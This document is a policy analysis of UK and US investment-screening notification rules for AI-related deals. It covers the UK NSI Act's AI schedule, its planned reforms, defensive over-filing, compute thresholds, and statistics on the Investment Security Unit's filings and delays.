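# Notification Thresholds and Over-Reporting in the Oversight of Frontier AI Transactions

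## Notification rules and why firms file when in doubt

Investment screening is government review of acquisitions and investments for risks to national security or public order. For example, a company that plans to buy a stake in a chip designer tells a government office about the deal. Officials look at the buyer, the target and how much control changes hands, and in a small minority of cases the government attaches conditions or blocks the purchase. Screening systems have become more common. In a survey running to 2020, the OECD also found that most had come to cover much more of the economy, and that lower thresholds exposed far more transactions to possible scrutiny.

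When a notification rule covers a broad field of technology, many firms are unsure whether it applies to them. Some file anyway because they fear the penalty for not filing, a practice known as defensive notification. The number of these filings depends on how much a firm stands to lose, how much filing costs, and how clear the rule is.

### Who files and what the authority can do

The British rules come from the UK Parliament's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2021), in force since January 2022. Filings go to the Investment Security Unit in the Cabinet Office. Once the unit accepts a filing, a minister has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full security assessment. After the assessment, the minister can clear the deal, impose conditions, block it or, if it has already closed, unwind it. The rules also cover British buyers. The Cabinet Office's *National Security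 and Investment Act 2021* (2024), which explains how the minister expects to use the call-in power, gives the example of a British company with poor information security buying a sensitive part of a business.

The American authority is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that the Treasury chairs. It reviews only deals with foreign buyers, either those that would give the buyer control of a US business or certain smaller investments in firms with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The parties file jointly. According to CFIUS, it can negotiate or impose conditions to reduce a risk, and can refer a case to the President, who then has 15 days to announce a decision.

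A mandatory notification is a filing the law requires, usually before a deal may close. In Britain, buyers must file when their ownership crosses certain thresholds in a firm active in any of 17 sensitive areas, including artificial intelligence and defence. A covered deal that closes without approval is legally void, and the buyer risks civil or criminal penalties.

Firms make voluntary notifications, which the law does not require, to obtain certainty. If a deal was not reported, the British minister can call it in within six months of learning of it and up to five years after it took place, though the five-year limit does not apply to void deals. In the United States, filing with the reviewing committee, CFIUS, is largely voluntary, but its power to review an unreported deal never expires, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Clearance brings a safe harbour, which stops CFIUS from reopening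 the deal except in narrow circumstances. Filing is mandatory mainly where a foreign government takes a substantial interest in certain businesses or where the target works with critical technologies. CFIUS accepted 140 short-form filings in 2025, only 51 of them under the mandatory rules.

### Shares, model weights and computing

A frontier AI transaction is a deal that transfers control of, or access to, a leading AI developer, its model weights or large-scale computing. Screening law developed around company purchases and fits them best.

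Under British law, a share purchase is a qualifying acquisition, which the government can review, if it takes the buyer's holding above 25%, above 50%, or to 75% or more. The Cabinet Office's *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition* (2023) gives the example of an investor who makes a qualifying acquisition by going from 20% to 30%. Buying another 10% usually doesn't count, because 40% is below the next threshold, but a further 15% does, because it takes the investor to 55%. If the target works in one of the 17 areas, the buyer must notify the government of any purchase that crosses a threshold. In an example from the 2024 statement, a British investor must notify when taking 49% of a start-up that develops AI technology. A smaller stake can also give "material influence" over a company's policy, for instance where a 20% holder is the largest shareholder and other shareholders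 defer to it. The government can call in such a deal, but the buyer has no duty to report it.

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. They determine what output the model gives for an input, according to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Whoever holds a copy can run the model. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that an attacker who obtained a developer's weights would have a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them. A buyer may therefore get much of what it wants from an AI company by acquiring the weights alone, without any change in who owns the company.

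The British Act does cover assets of this sort. Its definition includes "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value, and it lists source code, algorithms and software as examples. Weights are not listed, but they fit the general definition comfortably. A person gains control of an asset by becoming able to use it, or to use it more than before, so a licence is enough. In one of the Cabinet Office's examples, a university licenses AI research for robotics to a logistics company with a minority owner from a country where the state can access private data. The government might well call that deal in, but the university files voluntarily because the mandatory duty does not extend to assets. Ministers can extend the duty by regulation.

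Large-scale computing matters because training a model uses so much of it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 processor running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A developer would need roughly 53,000 of these processors to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in a week, and more in practice because real training runs fall short of the rated speed.

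Under the British Act, a developer that buys chips acquires tangible property, and renting them may also count as an acquisition. Under the 2023 guidance, a contract giving one firm the right to use another's equipment is a qualifying acquisition. The equipment in that example belongs to a manufacturer, and it is debatable whether an ordinary cloud contract, where the customer never touches a particular machine, gives the same kind of right. Either way, filing would be voluntary.

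### Four kinds of threshold and the error each invites

A notification threshold is the line above which parties must report a transaction. Lawmakers have four main materials to build it from.

Ownership share is the easiest measure to check, but a buyer's influence does not depend only on crossing a set percentage. A buyer who stops at exactly 25% stays below the first British threshold, whatever side agreements it has signed. The same threshold also covers deals that change nothing of substance. If a parent company moves a subsidiary from one of its holding companies to another, the 2023 guidance treats this as an acquisition, and the group must file if the subsidiary works in a sensitive area.

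A threshold based on deal value exempts small transactions on the assumption that they are harmless. That assumption is poor for a licence to copy model weights, because the price reflects commercial terms and a dangerous transfer can be cheap or even free. The British regulations use a related measure, turnover, in a few places, and officials have had trouble with it. Respondents to a consultation on the communications rules welcomed a change that would spare firms from working out a third party's turnover to learn whether they were covered. Some of the same respondents worried that dropping another turnover threshold would bring small repair companies under the rules. In the UK government's response to the consultation, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), ministers settled on a physical test for cable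 repair at sea, based on whether the company operates a repair vessel.

An activity definition describes what the target does, such as developing AI for certain purposes. It comes closest to the actual risk, but its wording is open to interpretation, so a firm near the boundary cannot be sure whether the definition applies. Some respondents told the British government that its proposed AI definition would lead to over-notification of routine, low-risk business, and some asked for a threshold based on computing power instead.

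A notification threshold can be based on training compute, which a developer can calculate, so a numerical line removes much of the doubt about whether to file. But compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds as a first filter for notification, accept that a threshold may cover too many models if it is set low and too few if it is set high. The right threshold also changes over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats better algorithms as the most widely discussed threat to compute thresholds, since each improvement lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that the EU threshold, which is in force, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, since revoked, both ignore compute used after training, which can also make a model more capable.

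### The filing decision

Take a firm that cannot tell whether a mandatory rule covers its deal. Let *p* be the probability that it does, *L* the loss the firm should expect if the deal is covered and it stays silent, and *C* the cost of filing, including lawyers, any official fee and the price of waiting. Silence costs *p* × *L* on average. Filing costs *C* whether or not the rule turns out to apply. So the firm files when

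*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *L*.

The ratio *C* / *L* is the break-even probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm sees a 3% chance that the rule covers it. If it is covered, not filing would cost it £20 million (*L*) from unwinding a void purchase, lost financing and a fine. Filing costs £100,000 (*C*). The expected cost of not filing is therefore £600,000, six times the cost of filing. The break-even probability is 0.5%, so the firm would file even if its lawyers were 99% sure that the rule did not apply. A hundred firms in this position would all file, although the law would require only about three of them to do so.

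Here is how the choice changes when one item in the example moves and the rest stay put:

| Change to the illustrative case | *L* | *C* | Break-even | Firm at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £20m | £100,000 | 0.5% | files |
| Lighter penalties halve the loss | £10m | £100,000 | 1% | files |
| Only a one-in-ten chance that silence has consequences | £2m | £100,000 | 5% | stays silent |
| Eight weeks' delay at £50,000 a week | £20m | £500,000 | 2.5% | files |
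| Eight weeks' delay at £100,000 a week | £20m | £900,000 | 4.5% | stays silent |

Eight weeks is a realistic wait in Britain. The average filing in 2025–26 took 11 working days to be accepted, according to the law firm Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), and the review that follows can take another 30. *Our response to the Cabinet Office consultation* (2025), by the financial industry body TheCityUK, reports that international investors regard British screening as an additional cost of doing business. The table's row on weak enforcement probably describes Britain less well, because a covered deal that closes without approval is void even if no official notices, and a later buyer's or lender's lawyers may find out.

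Higher fees, longer delays and lighter penalties reduce filings by raising the break-even point. Once it passes 3%, all hundred firms stop filing, including the three whose deals the law was meant to catch. Clearer wording changes *p* instead. Suppose a redraft lets 90 of the firms see that they are outside the rule and leaves the other ten with a 30% chance each of being covered. Those ten file, so the authority still hears of about three covered deals but receives 90 fewer filings, with no change to the penalty.

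Officials can also settle the doubt themselves. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on notifiable acquisitions* lets parties in significant uncertainty ask for the government's view, but the answer is not legal advice, so a cautious buyer may still file. The United States has made one kind of filing easier. CFIUS generally limits the short form, called a declaration, to five pages, and its *Filing guidance* lists no fee and a 30-day assessment. A full notice can carry a fee based on the deal's value and take 45 days, then 45 more. Between 2022 and 2024, however, the committee answered 23% of declarations by asking for a full notice, so a firm choosing the short form should allow for a nearly one-in-four chance of having to file both.

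The same calculation applies to voluntary notification, except that *p* is the chance that the authority would pursue the deal later if the firm did not file. That risk lasts five years in Britain and indefinitely in the United States, so filing can be worth the cost.

So far the example has assumed that the buyer has nothing to fear from review. If the buyer instead has a 5% chance of losing a deal worth £30 million to it because of review, the expected cost of filing rises by £1.5 million. The break-even point rises to 8%, so at 3% the buyer does not file. On this reasoning, a notification rule most easily draws filings from the parties that worry the authority least, which is a reason to be careful about treating a large number of filings as a sign of success.

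### Measuring what the filings are worth

The out-of-scope share, meaning the share of filings that the authority finds were not required, is the closest measure of defensive notification. It is imperfect because a firm that files out of doubt may turn out to be covered, and because officials may not bother to decide whether a plainly harmless deal was in scope. Published figures rarely isolate this share. Mondaq's *EU FDI screening adapts to evolving geopolitical risks* reports that EU countries handled 3,136 cases in 2024 and formally screened 41% of them, and attributes the fall from 56% a year earlier largely to Sweden's broad new system. The remaining 59% suggests some over-notification, meaning filings the rules did not require, but only weakly, because the total includes cases that authorities opened themselves.

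The hit rate is the share of reviewed filings that the authority takes into in-depth review. It is easy to calculate but also easy to misread, because it doesn't measure how many filings the law required. Suppose two countries each receive 1,000 filings and take 50 into in-depth review, so both have a hit rate of 5%. In the first, the law required every filing. In the second, 500 filings came from firms the law never covered, so only the second has a problem with defensive filing.

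Real figures are ambiguous in the same way. British officials reviewed 1,471 mandatory filings and late applications up to March 2024 and called in 72, a rate of 4.9%, according to the UK government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2024). The rate for defence was 4.7%, although officials had deliberately made the defence rules broad so that they would see every deal that might pose a risk. By 2025–26, Goodwin reports, 98.9% of transactions went ahead without intervention. *More screenings, but fewer interventions*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, asks whether interventions fell because the government was seeing fewer risky deals or because of the reach of mandatory filing, and the hit rate alone cannot answer that.

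Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. Notes to the OECD's *Managing security implications of international investment* report that Germany cleared 98% of deals without conditions in 2022 and Spain 86%, while France attached conditions to 44% in 2023. The OECD warns that such outcomes are not directly comparable because screening systems differ in design.

Time to decision should be measured from the day the parties submit a filing to the day they get a final answer. Official deadlines cover only part of that period. In Britain the 30 working days start only on acceptance, and the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* page says the wait for acceptance may vary with demand. A surge of filings could therefore lengthen the total wait even if the reviewing unit met every deadline. In the United States, parties withdrew 58 notices during investigation in 2025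 and refiled 51 of them, which restarts the clock. Slow decisions are one sign that an authority has too much to read. Excess reports also make useful information harder to find, a separate harm that time to decision does not measure.

Coverage, the share of risky transactions that parties report, matters most for security, but nobody can observe it because the authority doesn't know how many risky deals go unreported. The British government acknowledged this in its 2024 report and looked for indirect signs, such as how many call-ins began with its own market monitoring (14 of 123). A low number could mean that few risky deals escape, or that the monitoring is weak. The OECD suspects that monitoring is weak in the European Union. According to Clifford Chance's *OECD sheds light on two years of EU FDI screening mechanism* (2023), authorities there have limited means of detection and are unlikely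 to find reviewable deals that nobody reports.

In 2025, CFIUS in the United States identified "thousands of potential non-notified transactions", investigated 90, opened formal inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. Nobody knows how many of the thousands it did not investigate would have led to a request for a filing. Fully investigating a random sample of them would give a rough estimate of coverage, but only for deals that leave a public trace. A share purchase will often appear in the open sources the British unit uses (news reports, the company register and the land register), but a licensee can receive a copy of a model's weights without the transfer appearing in any of them.

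## How the United Kingdom defines artificial intelligence for mandatory notification

British law requires a filing when a buyer's holding crosses an ownership threshold and the target works in a sensitive area. Ownership is easy to calculate, so for an AI company nearly all the doubt is about whether its work falls within the legal definition of AI, which the government has been rewriting since July 2025.

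### The test a buyer has to apply

Once a purchase crosses one of the ownership thresholds (25%, 50% or 75%), the buyer checks the target's work against the regulations in *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), which describe each of the 17 sensitive areas in its own schedule. A company falls within a schedule only if it carries out the listed activity in the United Kingdom. A developer that does all its research and engineering in California is therefore outside the AI schedule, even if it has thousands of British customers.

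Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Act* describes the regime as "agnostic as to deal value", so buying 30% of a two-person start-up for £50,000 requires the same filing as a billion-pound takeover. Some schedules exempt small companies. The communications schedule, for example, applies to network providers only if their relevant turnover reaches £50 million. The AI schedule sets no minimum for turnover, staff, computing power or the capability of a company's models.

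The buyer's nationality makes no difference either, and ministers do look hard at domestic buyers. In RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary of 28 September 2026, Dan Spacie reports that 52% of the deals called in during 2025–26 had a buyer associated with the UK, against 30% for China. (Some deals have buyers from several countries.)

A buyer that completes a covered deal without approval commits a criminal offence, according to Reed Smith's *Key outcomes of the government's response*. The deal is also void, so in law the buyer never acquired the shares. The law firm Wiggin says anyone materially affected by a void deal can apply to have it validated retrospectively. That helps a buyer who made an honest mistake, but nobody can safely sell the shares or lend against them until the government validates the deal.

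### The 2021 wording

The AI schedule in the 2021 regulations first defines artificial intelligence, then lists the activities that bring a company into scope. It defines AI as technology that enables "the programming or training of a device or software" to perceive environments through data, interpret data using automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make "recommendations, predictions or decisions", all with a view to a specific objective. Cognitive abilities include reasoning, perception, communication, learning and "organisation". An ordinary spam filter arguably meets the definition, since it takes in messages, interprets them and decides where they go.

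The list of activities does more to limit the schedule. A company is covered if it carries on "research into artificial intelligence", or if it is "developing or producing goods, software or technology that use artificial intelligence". In either case the work must serve at least one of three purposes:

- "the identification or tracking of objects, people or events";
- advanced robotics;
- cyber security.

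Much of the doubt comes from the word "use". A company can develop software that uses AI without building any AI, by putting another firm's model inside its product. The general definitions at the front of the regulations make this reading more plausible, because "development" includes "integration design" and "production" includes integration, testing and quality assurance. A till manufacturer that buys an image-recognition model, connects it to a camera and checks that it can tell apples from pears is probably producing goods that use AI to identify objects.

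The word "events" is just as troublesome. Read literally, it includes a late payment, a worn bearing or a sudden rise in demand for a product, so it covers a large part of business analytics. It is also unclear whose purpose counts when a company sells a general tool and a customer uses it to track people.

The drafters could have excluded harmless products from the AI schedule, as they did from the neighbouring robotics schedule. The draft that Parliament approved in 2021 left machines readily available to consumers, including robotic toys and vacuum cleaners, out of the robotics schedule. The AI schedule has no exclusion for consumer goods. A company making robot vacuum cleaners is therefore outside the robotics schedule, but appears to fall within the AI schedule if its machine uses AI to recognise a chair leg.

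Lawyers blame wording like this for defensive notification. McDermott's *UK Reforms National Security and Investment Regime* (2025) attributes "too many filings" across the British system to the regime's breadth and to unclear guidance. The firm does not say how many filings it considers unnecessary.

### The July 2025 proposals and the objections

The government proposed its first changes to the regulations on 22 July 2025. The AI schedule would no longer cover companies using "off the shelf" AI as a tool in their internal processes. It would add companies developing AI systems if their work produced technology not available to consumers, created or improved AI capabilities, or increased the speed of computation. Coverage under these additions would be based on how a company's work affects AI itself, rather than on the AI's purpose as in the 2021 wording.

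The consultation drew 41 responses, and 25 addressed the AI schedule, more than any other schedule. Law firms sent 39% of the responses submitted through the online form and businesses in the covered areas sent another 28%, so the government heard mainly from people who make filings or advise on them. The responses are therefore good evidence of where the language is confusing, but weaker evidence of how much risk a narrower rule would miss.

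Respondents broadly welcomed the AI proposals, but some still found the schedule too broad. Some of these asked for a computing-power threshold, and others for an explicit exclusion for companies that license AI from someone else and do not develop it further. The draft excluded only consumer AI, so a company paying for a business version of a familiar chatbot could not be sure that the exclusion applied.

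The remaining requests concerned two tests in the draft, Condition A and Condition B. Respondents wanted Condition A to apply only when a company changed how an AI system functions, so that minor technical alterations would not count. They wanted Condition B limited to sensitive work, such as safety and security testing of frontier models or testing sold as a service. The concern about Condition B is understandable, because almost any company tests a new AI tool before giving it to staff.

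### The decisions of 12 March 2026

The UK government accepted most of this. It decided to exclude the use of non-consumer AI systems for routine business, the use of licensed third-party systems, and certain modifications and tests done as part of routine deployment or IT policy. It will also split Condition A and confine it to entities that create or modify AI systems themselves, which in most cases excludes companies that are only end users. Ministers promised to reconsider the scope for testing so that it follows national security concerns more closely, without yet saying which kinds of test would qualify.

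They did not adopt a computing-power threshold and gave no reason. The new boundary will therefore depend on words such as "modify" and "routine", which the schedule or its guidance will have to explain. Norton Rose Fulbright's *UK National Security and Investment Act*, written in April 2026, similarly says that whether the package as a whole makes things much clearer will depend on guidance that nobody had yet seen.

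These changes are not yet law. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026), published in July, says the government "intends to lay" the regulations before Parliament. Spacie's commentary in late September described the changes as subject to secondary legislation, and there was no sign by early December that ministers had laid the regulations. Once ministers lay a draft, both Houses must approve it. The 2021 regulations then took effect eight weeks after the minister signed them, so the new definition is unlikely to apply before 2027.

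Until then, the 2021 wording remains binding. A buyer may have to report a deal even if ministers have said they no longer want such deals reported, because a statement of intent does not stop an unreported deal from being void.

### Three firms under the old and planned rules

Suppose an investor is buying 40% of a furniture retailer whose website answers customers through a licensed chatbot. Under the 2021 wording, the retailer is almost certainly outside the schedule, because it does no AI research and answering customers' questions is not one of the three purposes. But suppose its staff have connected the chatbot to the order system, where it flags orders that look fraudulent. A cautious lawyer could argue that the retailer has produced software that uses AI to identify events. The argument is weak, with perhaps a one-in-fifty chance of being right, but in the earlier worked example filing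 was worthwhile at anything above one in two hundred. The March 2026 decisions would remove this doubt, because the retailer uses a licensed system for routine business and so falls under two of the planned exclusions.

Another possible target is a 12-person company that adapts an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights for download. The company fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own examples) to read building surveys, and sells the result to insurers. It develops software that uses AI, so under the 2021 wording, whether a buyer must notify depends on the software's purpose. Summarising the text of a survey is probably not a listed purpose. Marking cracks in the surveyor's photographs is the identification of objects, which is listed, so a buyer would have to notify. An ordinary product update could therefore bring the company into scope between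 the signing of a deal and its completion.

The planned rule applies a different test, which may be less favourable to the survey company. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the company modifies an AI system and would be covered unless it qualifies for the exclusion for certain modifications in routine deployment. A firm that tunes a model for its own office has a good claim to that exclusion, but a firm that sells the tuned model has a weaker one. If the final schedule drops the three purposes, the survey company could be covered even if its product only summarises text, and the reform would have brought in a harmless business that the 2021 wording left out.

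A computing-power threshold would exempt the survey company, since fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model. It would also exempt a company that uses little computation to tune the same model to find exploitable software flaws, and a security official would want to know about the acquisition of such a company.

The third target is a London company that trains its own general-purpose models, which are among the most capable in the world. The 2021 wording fits this company awkwardly. It does research into AI, but the schedule applies only if that research serves one of the three purposes, and a general-purpose model is not built for any one in particular. In practice a buyer would file, because frontier models find security flaws and recognise objects in images. But coverage depends on those particular uses, so the schedule describes a maker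 of shoplifting cameras more directly than it describes a frontier developer. The planned rule corrects this by covering companies that create AI systems.

Even then, an investor taking 20% of the London company would not have to notify, nor would a customer licensing a copy of its weights.

Together, the planned changes should spare many ordinary users of AI from asking whether they are covered, and should make clear that frontier developers are. The changes are least helpful to companies that adapt other people's models. These companies are likely to far outnumber frontier developers, so the wording of the exclusion for modifications will probably affect the number of defensive filings more than anything else in the AI schedule.

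### Why data centres get no minimum size

While narrowing the AI schedule, ministers decided to widen the one for data infrastructure. The 2021 version mainly covers companies that handle data for public bodies or connect communications networks. The planned version adds all data centres run by third parties, together with certain cloud and managed service providers. Several respondents asked for a materiality threshold to exclude sites whose loss would not seriously affect national security.

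The government considered a size threshold for data centres and rejected it for two reasons. A threshold might exclude a small data centre that is critical to an important service. It might also let one buyer acquire many sites that each fall below it. With a threshold of 10 megawatts, for instance, a buyer could acquire a dozen 8-megawatt data centres and control 96 megawatts without making a mandatory filing.

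The argument about small critical sites is sound, because a data centre's power supply indicates little about whose data it holds, wherever the threshold is set. The argument about accumulation is weaker, because the government's own plans for the energy sector solve the same problem. Norton Rose Fulbright explain that, under those plans, a buyer will have to file when an acquisition takes its group's total generating capacity to 500 megawatts, and again at each further 500. A separate rule covers any single generating asset of 100 megawatts or more. A buyer cannot avoid the cumulative threshold by purchasing small plants, and an owner with a large portfolio does not have to file for every addition. The government has not explained why a cumulative rule would not work for data centres.

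Ministers do intend to set a minimum size for small water companies, where the number of customers served is a fair guide to the harm a hostile owner could do. Computing power is a less reliable guide to that harm for both data centres and AI models. The government's two objections would also apply to a threshold for AI computing, because a modest amount may be enough for a dangerous purpose and a buyer can assemble a large amount from small pieces.

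### The expected effect on filings

During the consultation, the government estimated that the whole package, covering every sector, would lead to between 10 fewer and 35 more mandatory filings a year. Norton Rose Fulbright gives the midpoint as 10 more. By comparison, total notifications rose by 181 in 2025–26, to 1,324, with the regulations unchanged. The government's estimates therefore imply that the reform will affect who files much more than it affects the number of filings.

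The estimate is also uncertain. Several respondents thought that the government had underestimated the additional filings from data centres. Officials replied that the available data made accurate prediction difficult. They kept the original figures and promised to monitor the numbers. The estimate also predates the extra AI exclusions of March 2026, which should lower it somewhat. An updated impact assessment is due when the regulations reach Parliament.

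The government also plans to exempt certain internal reorganisations and the appointment of liquidators, special administrators and official receivers. The minister announced this in July 2025 and acknowledged that low-risk filings take up officials' time, saying the change would "free up Government time to focus more closely on higher-risk transactions" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

### The argument over deliberate breadth

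The government defends its broad wording. It calls the semiconductor schedule "intentionally broad" because chips have both civilian and military uses and many other critical technologies depend on them. Its critical minerals schedule will cover some minerals that Britain hardly produces, because the government anticipates future projects. It rejected a list of exclusions for suppliers to the emergency services because they are so varied that a list might weaken the safeguards.

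These decisions reflect a judgment that missing a dangerous sale is worse than requiring an unnecessary filing. An unnecessary filing costs the parties fees and takes several weeks. A sale that officials never hear about could put a sensitive capability in hostile hands, and they may not discover it in time to act. The slow pace of amendment strengthens the case for a broad definition. The 2021 definition is still in force more than sixteen months after the consultation opened, so if a narrow definition leaves out an important new technology, the gap may last for years.

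The government also argues that broad wording need not produce many filings. Its synthetic biology schedule is long and complex but leads to few notifications compared with other schedules, which officials take as a sign that its breadth is limited in practice. They may be right, but the low number could also mean that Britain has few synthetic biology companies to buy, or that some buyers do not realise the schedule applies to them.

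The AI schedule shows that a broad definition can bring in harmless firms without covering the technology that later matters most. Its wording on use is broad enough that a retailer might worry about being covered, but its list of purposes, written a year before ChatGPT appeared, does not mention general-purpose models.

Business groups think the reforms do too little. TheCityUK considers the package "unlikely to meaningfully reduce the burden on business". The BVCA, which represents private-capital investors, has complained that Britain received 866 notifications in the year to March 2023, almost double the American figure despite its much smaller market. The comparison is unfair, since American screening applies only to foreign buyers and is mostly voluntary. The BVCA is more persuasive when it says that some members went through very time-consuming reviews merely to invest alongside others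 or add to an existing stake.

TheCityUK wants the government to cover fewer transactions and talk to firms more before they file. These changes would directly reduce firms' doubt about whether they must notify, and a firm that learns early that it is outside the rules has no reason to do so. Its proposal to soften the consequences of non-compliance is riskier, because covered firms would also have less reason to file. Its suggested fast track would help each firm that files but could increase the total number of notifications, since easier filing makes it sensible to report on slighter doubts.

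Its other suggestion is to let some parties notify after closing. That may be reasonable for a warehouse or a power station, because the government can order a sale and the asset will still be there. It would be a bad rule for a company that holds valuable model weights, because a buyer could copy them on the day the deal closed, and a later order to sell the shares would not ensure that every copy was returned.

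## What British filing data show about workload and gaps

British ministers accept unnecessary filings so that they can see dangerous sales, while critics say the filings overwhelm the officials who read them. The government must publish yearly statistics on screening, which allow a partial test of both positions. If filings were overwhelming the Investment Security Unit, waits would lengthen, or officials would miss deadlines or choose cases less carefully. If mandatory filing gave officials a good view of the market, they would find few worrying deals by other means.

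### The growth in filings

Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) gives the number of filings for each year ending in March. A&O Shearman's *Business as usual* (2026) gives the number of final orders, which block a deal, unwind it or attach conditions.

| Year | Filings received | Change | Final orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 865 | | 15 |
| 2023–24 | 906 | +5% | 5 |
| 2024–25 | 1,143 | +26% | 17 |
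| 2025–26 | 1,324 | +16% | 9 |

Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) breaks the latest total into 1,135 mandatory filings, 147 voluntary ones and 42 retrospective applications to validate deals that had closed without the required approval. The Cabinet Office announcement of the official report confirms that officials reviewed 1,220 filings and called in 54 of them (4.4%), as well as six deals that nobody had notified. One of the nine final orders blocked a deal, and the other eight let deals go ahead with conditions.

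The government's 2020 impact assessment predicted 1,000 to 1,830 filings a year and 70 to 95 call-ins. Filings are within the predicted range, but call-ins are below theirs, so a filing leads to a full assessment less often than officials expected. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSI Act Annual Report 2025-26*, the prediction assumed a lower threshold for mandatory filing than the final law contains. The government therefore expected about this many filings from a broader duty to file.

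Since the rules stayed the same, Norton Rose Fulbright suggest that parties are doing more deals in the sensitive areas, or that more of them realise the rules apply. Most of the growth has been in defence. Its share of filings rose from 48% in 2023–24 to 58% in 2025–26, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026). Applied to the totals, those shares imply roughly 330 more defence filings, while total filings rose by 418, though some of these deals also count under other areas. White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) notes that the defence definition can cover even indirect subcontractors of the Ministry of Defence.

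AI probably contributed much less. AI accounted for 214 (15%) of the 1,471 mandatory and retrospective filings that officials reviewed between January 2022 and March 2024, according to the UK government's statutory review of December 2024. A&O Shearman report that AI has more recently fallen from fourth to sixth place among the areas that parties cite, despite rapid dealmaking in the industry. The AI definition may well cause unnecessary filings, but it is unlikely to be the main reason the unit is so much busier than two years ago.

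Baker McKenzie put AI's share of call-ins at 15% in 2023–24, 21% in 2024–25 and 7% in 2025–26. The fall in the last year was from about 12 deals to about four, so chance could explain part of it. None of the nine final orders in 2025–26 concerned AI.

The December 2024 review also gives a call-in rate for mandatory and retrospective filings in each area. For AI it was 5.1%, or 11 of 214. Adding up the review's figures for all 17 areas gives a rate of 6.7%, or 176 call-ins from 2,629 entries. This is a fairer comparison than the overall rate of 4.9%, because a deal that touches several areas counts once in each, and officials call in such deals more often. At 6.7%, AI would have had 14 call-ins instead of 11. The gap is consistent with a definition that brings in some harmless firms, but it is too small to prove it. The rates for advanced robotics (15.2%) and military and dual-use goods (14.1%)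 were much higher.

### Delay before and after the clock starts

Officials met the 30-day limit for every filing in 2025–26. But the limit runs only from acceptance, and nearly all the added delay in the first stage of screening has built up before that point. These are the median waits, in working days:

| Stage | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Filing to acceptance, mandatory | 7 | 11 |
| Filing to acceptance, voluntary | 8 | 13 |
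| Acceptance to call-in, mandatory | 29 | 29 |
| Call-in to clearance, by the statutory clock | 24 | 24 |
| Call-in to clearance, actual time | 40 | 47 |
| Call-in to final order, by the statutory clock | 70 | 69 |
| Call-in to final order, actual time | 100 | 97 |

The time taken to accept a filing grew by more than half after filings rose 16%. This can happen when an office is working close to its capacity, because the filings it can't process build up in a queue. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) shows that the number of filings awaiting acceptance or rejection rose from 33 in 2024–25 to 78 in 2025–26. That year the unit received 1,324 filings, accepted 1,242 and rejected 37, which accounts exactly for the 45 extra filings in the queue. The unit had kept up the year before, when it received 1,143 filings and dealt with 1,147.

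At the 2025–26 pace of about five filings a day, a queue of 78 would take about 15 working days to clear. The same calculation for the earlier queue of 33 gives about seven days, which matches the median wait that year. A firm filing in April 2026 may therefore have waited longer than the 11-day median for the year, unless an unusually busy March had lengthened the queue.

A member of the House of Lords asked that April about waits in the latest quarter. Anderson (2026) replied for the government in a written answer, *Foreign Investment in UK*, giving only the medians for 2024–25 and saying newer figures would appear in the annual report. The day after that report came out, the government removed from its guidance a long-standing target of accepting filings within five working days, according to A&O Shearman.

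The government attributes the slower acceptance to the number of filings. Mills & Reeve's *NSIA annual report 2025/26* (2026) suggests another possible cause, that officials are checking more carefully whether filings are complete. Stricter checks would probably have increased rejections, but the unit rejected 37 filings in each of the last two years, so the number of filings is the better explanation.

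The unit accepted or rejected 132 more filings than the year before, an increase of about 12%, but without a headcount it is unclear whether each official handled more work or more officials shared it. The government says it is "taking steps" to speed up acceptance, which Norton Rose Fulbright presumes means adding resources. The government has also announced that the unit will move from the Cabinet Office to a new business department.

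The planned changes to the sensitive areas are unlikely to shorten the queue, since the government expects almost no change in the number of filings. In *It's that time of the year again*, Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues (2026) consider the exemption for internal reorganisations more promising.

Delay after acceptance has a different cause. The statutory clock stops while the parties answer formal requests for information, so the official count can stay level while the actual wait grows. Deals that officials called in and then cleared took a median of 24 days on the statutory clock in both years, but the actual wait rose from 40 days to 47. For deals that ended in a final order, Clifford Chance put the median time from filing to order at 122 working days, nearly six months, compared with 99 on the statutory clock.

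The volume of filings is less clearly the cause of these later delays. Officials used the 45-day extension for full assessments in 18 cases in 2025–26, down from 21 the year before, even though they had more cases. For deals ending in final orders, the median time from call-in has been about 100 working days in each of the past two years, up from 53 in 2023–24. But there are so few of these deals that one or two difficult negotiations can shift the median, and the government warns against reading a trend into the figures.

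The filing data show little sign that officials are choosing cases less carefully. Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* gives 1,079 filings reviewed in 2024–25 and 1,220 a year later, a rise of 13%. The number called in rose by 10%, from 49 to 54. If the additional filings had all been harmless and officials had kept the same standards, the number of call-ins would have stayed level. The share called in barely changed, which suggests that the new filings carried nearly as much risk as the old ones, although officials might also be calling in a roughly fixed share out of habit or because of limited capacity.

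So far, the filings have slowed the first stage of review but have not overwhelmed the system. This mainly affects the parties, whose deals are delayed. If the queue keeps growing, it could become a security problem, because officials need time to notice which filings deserve attention.

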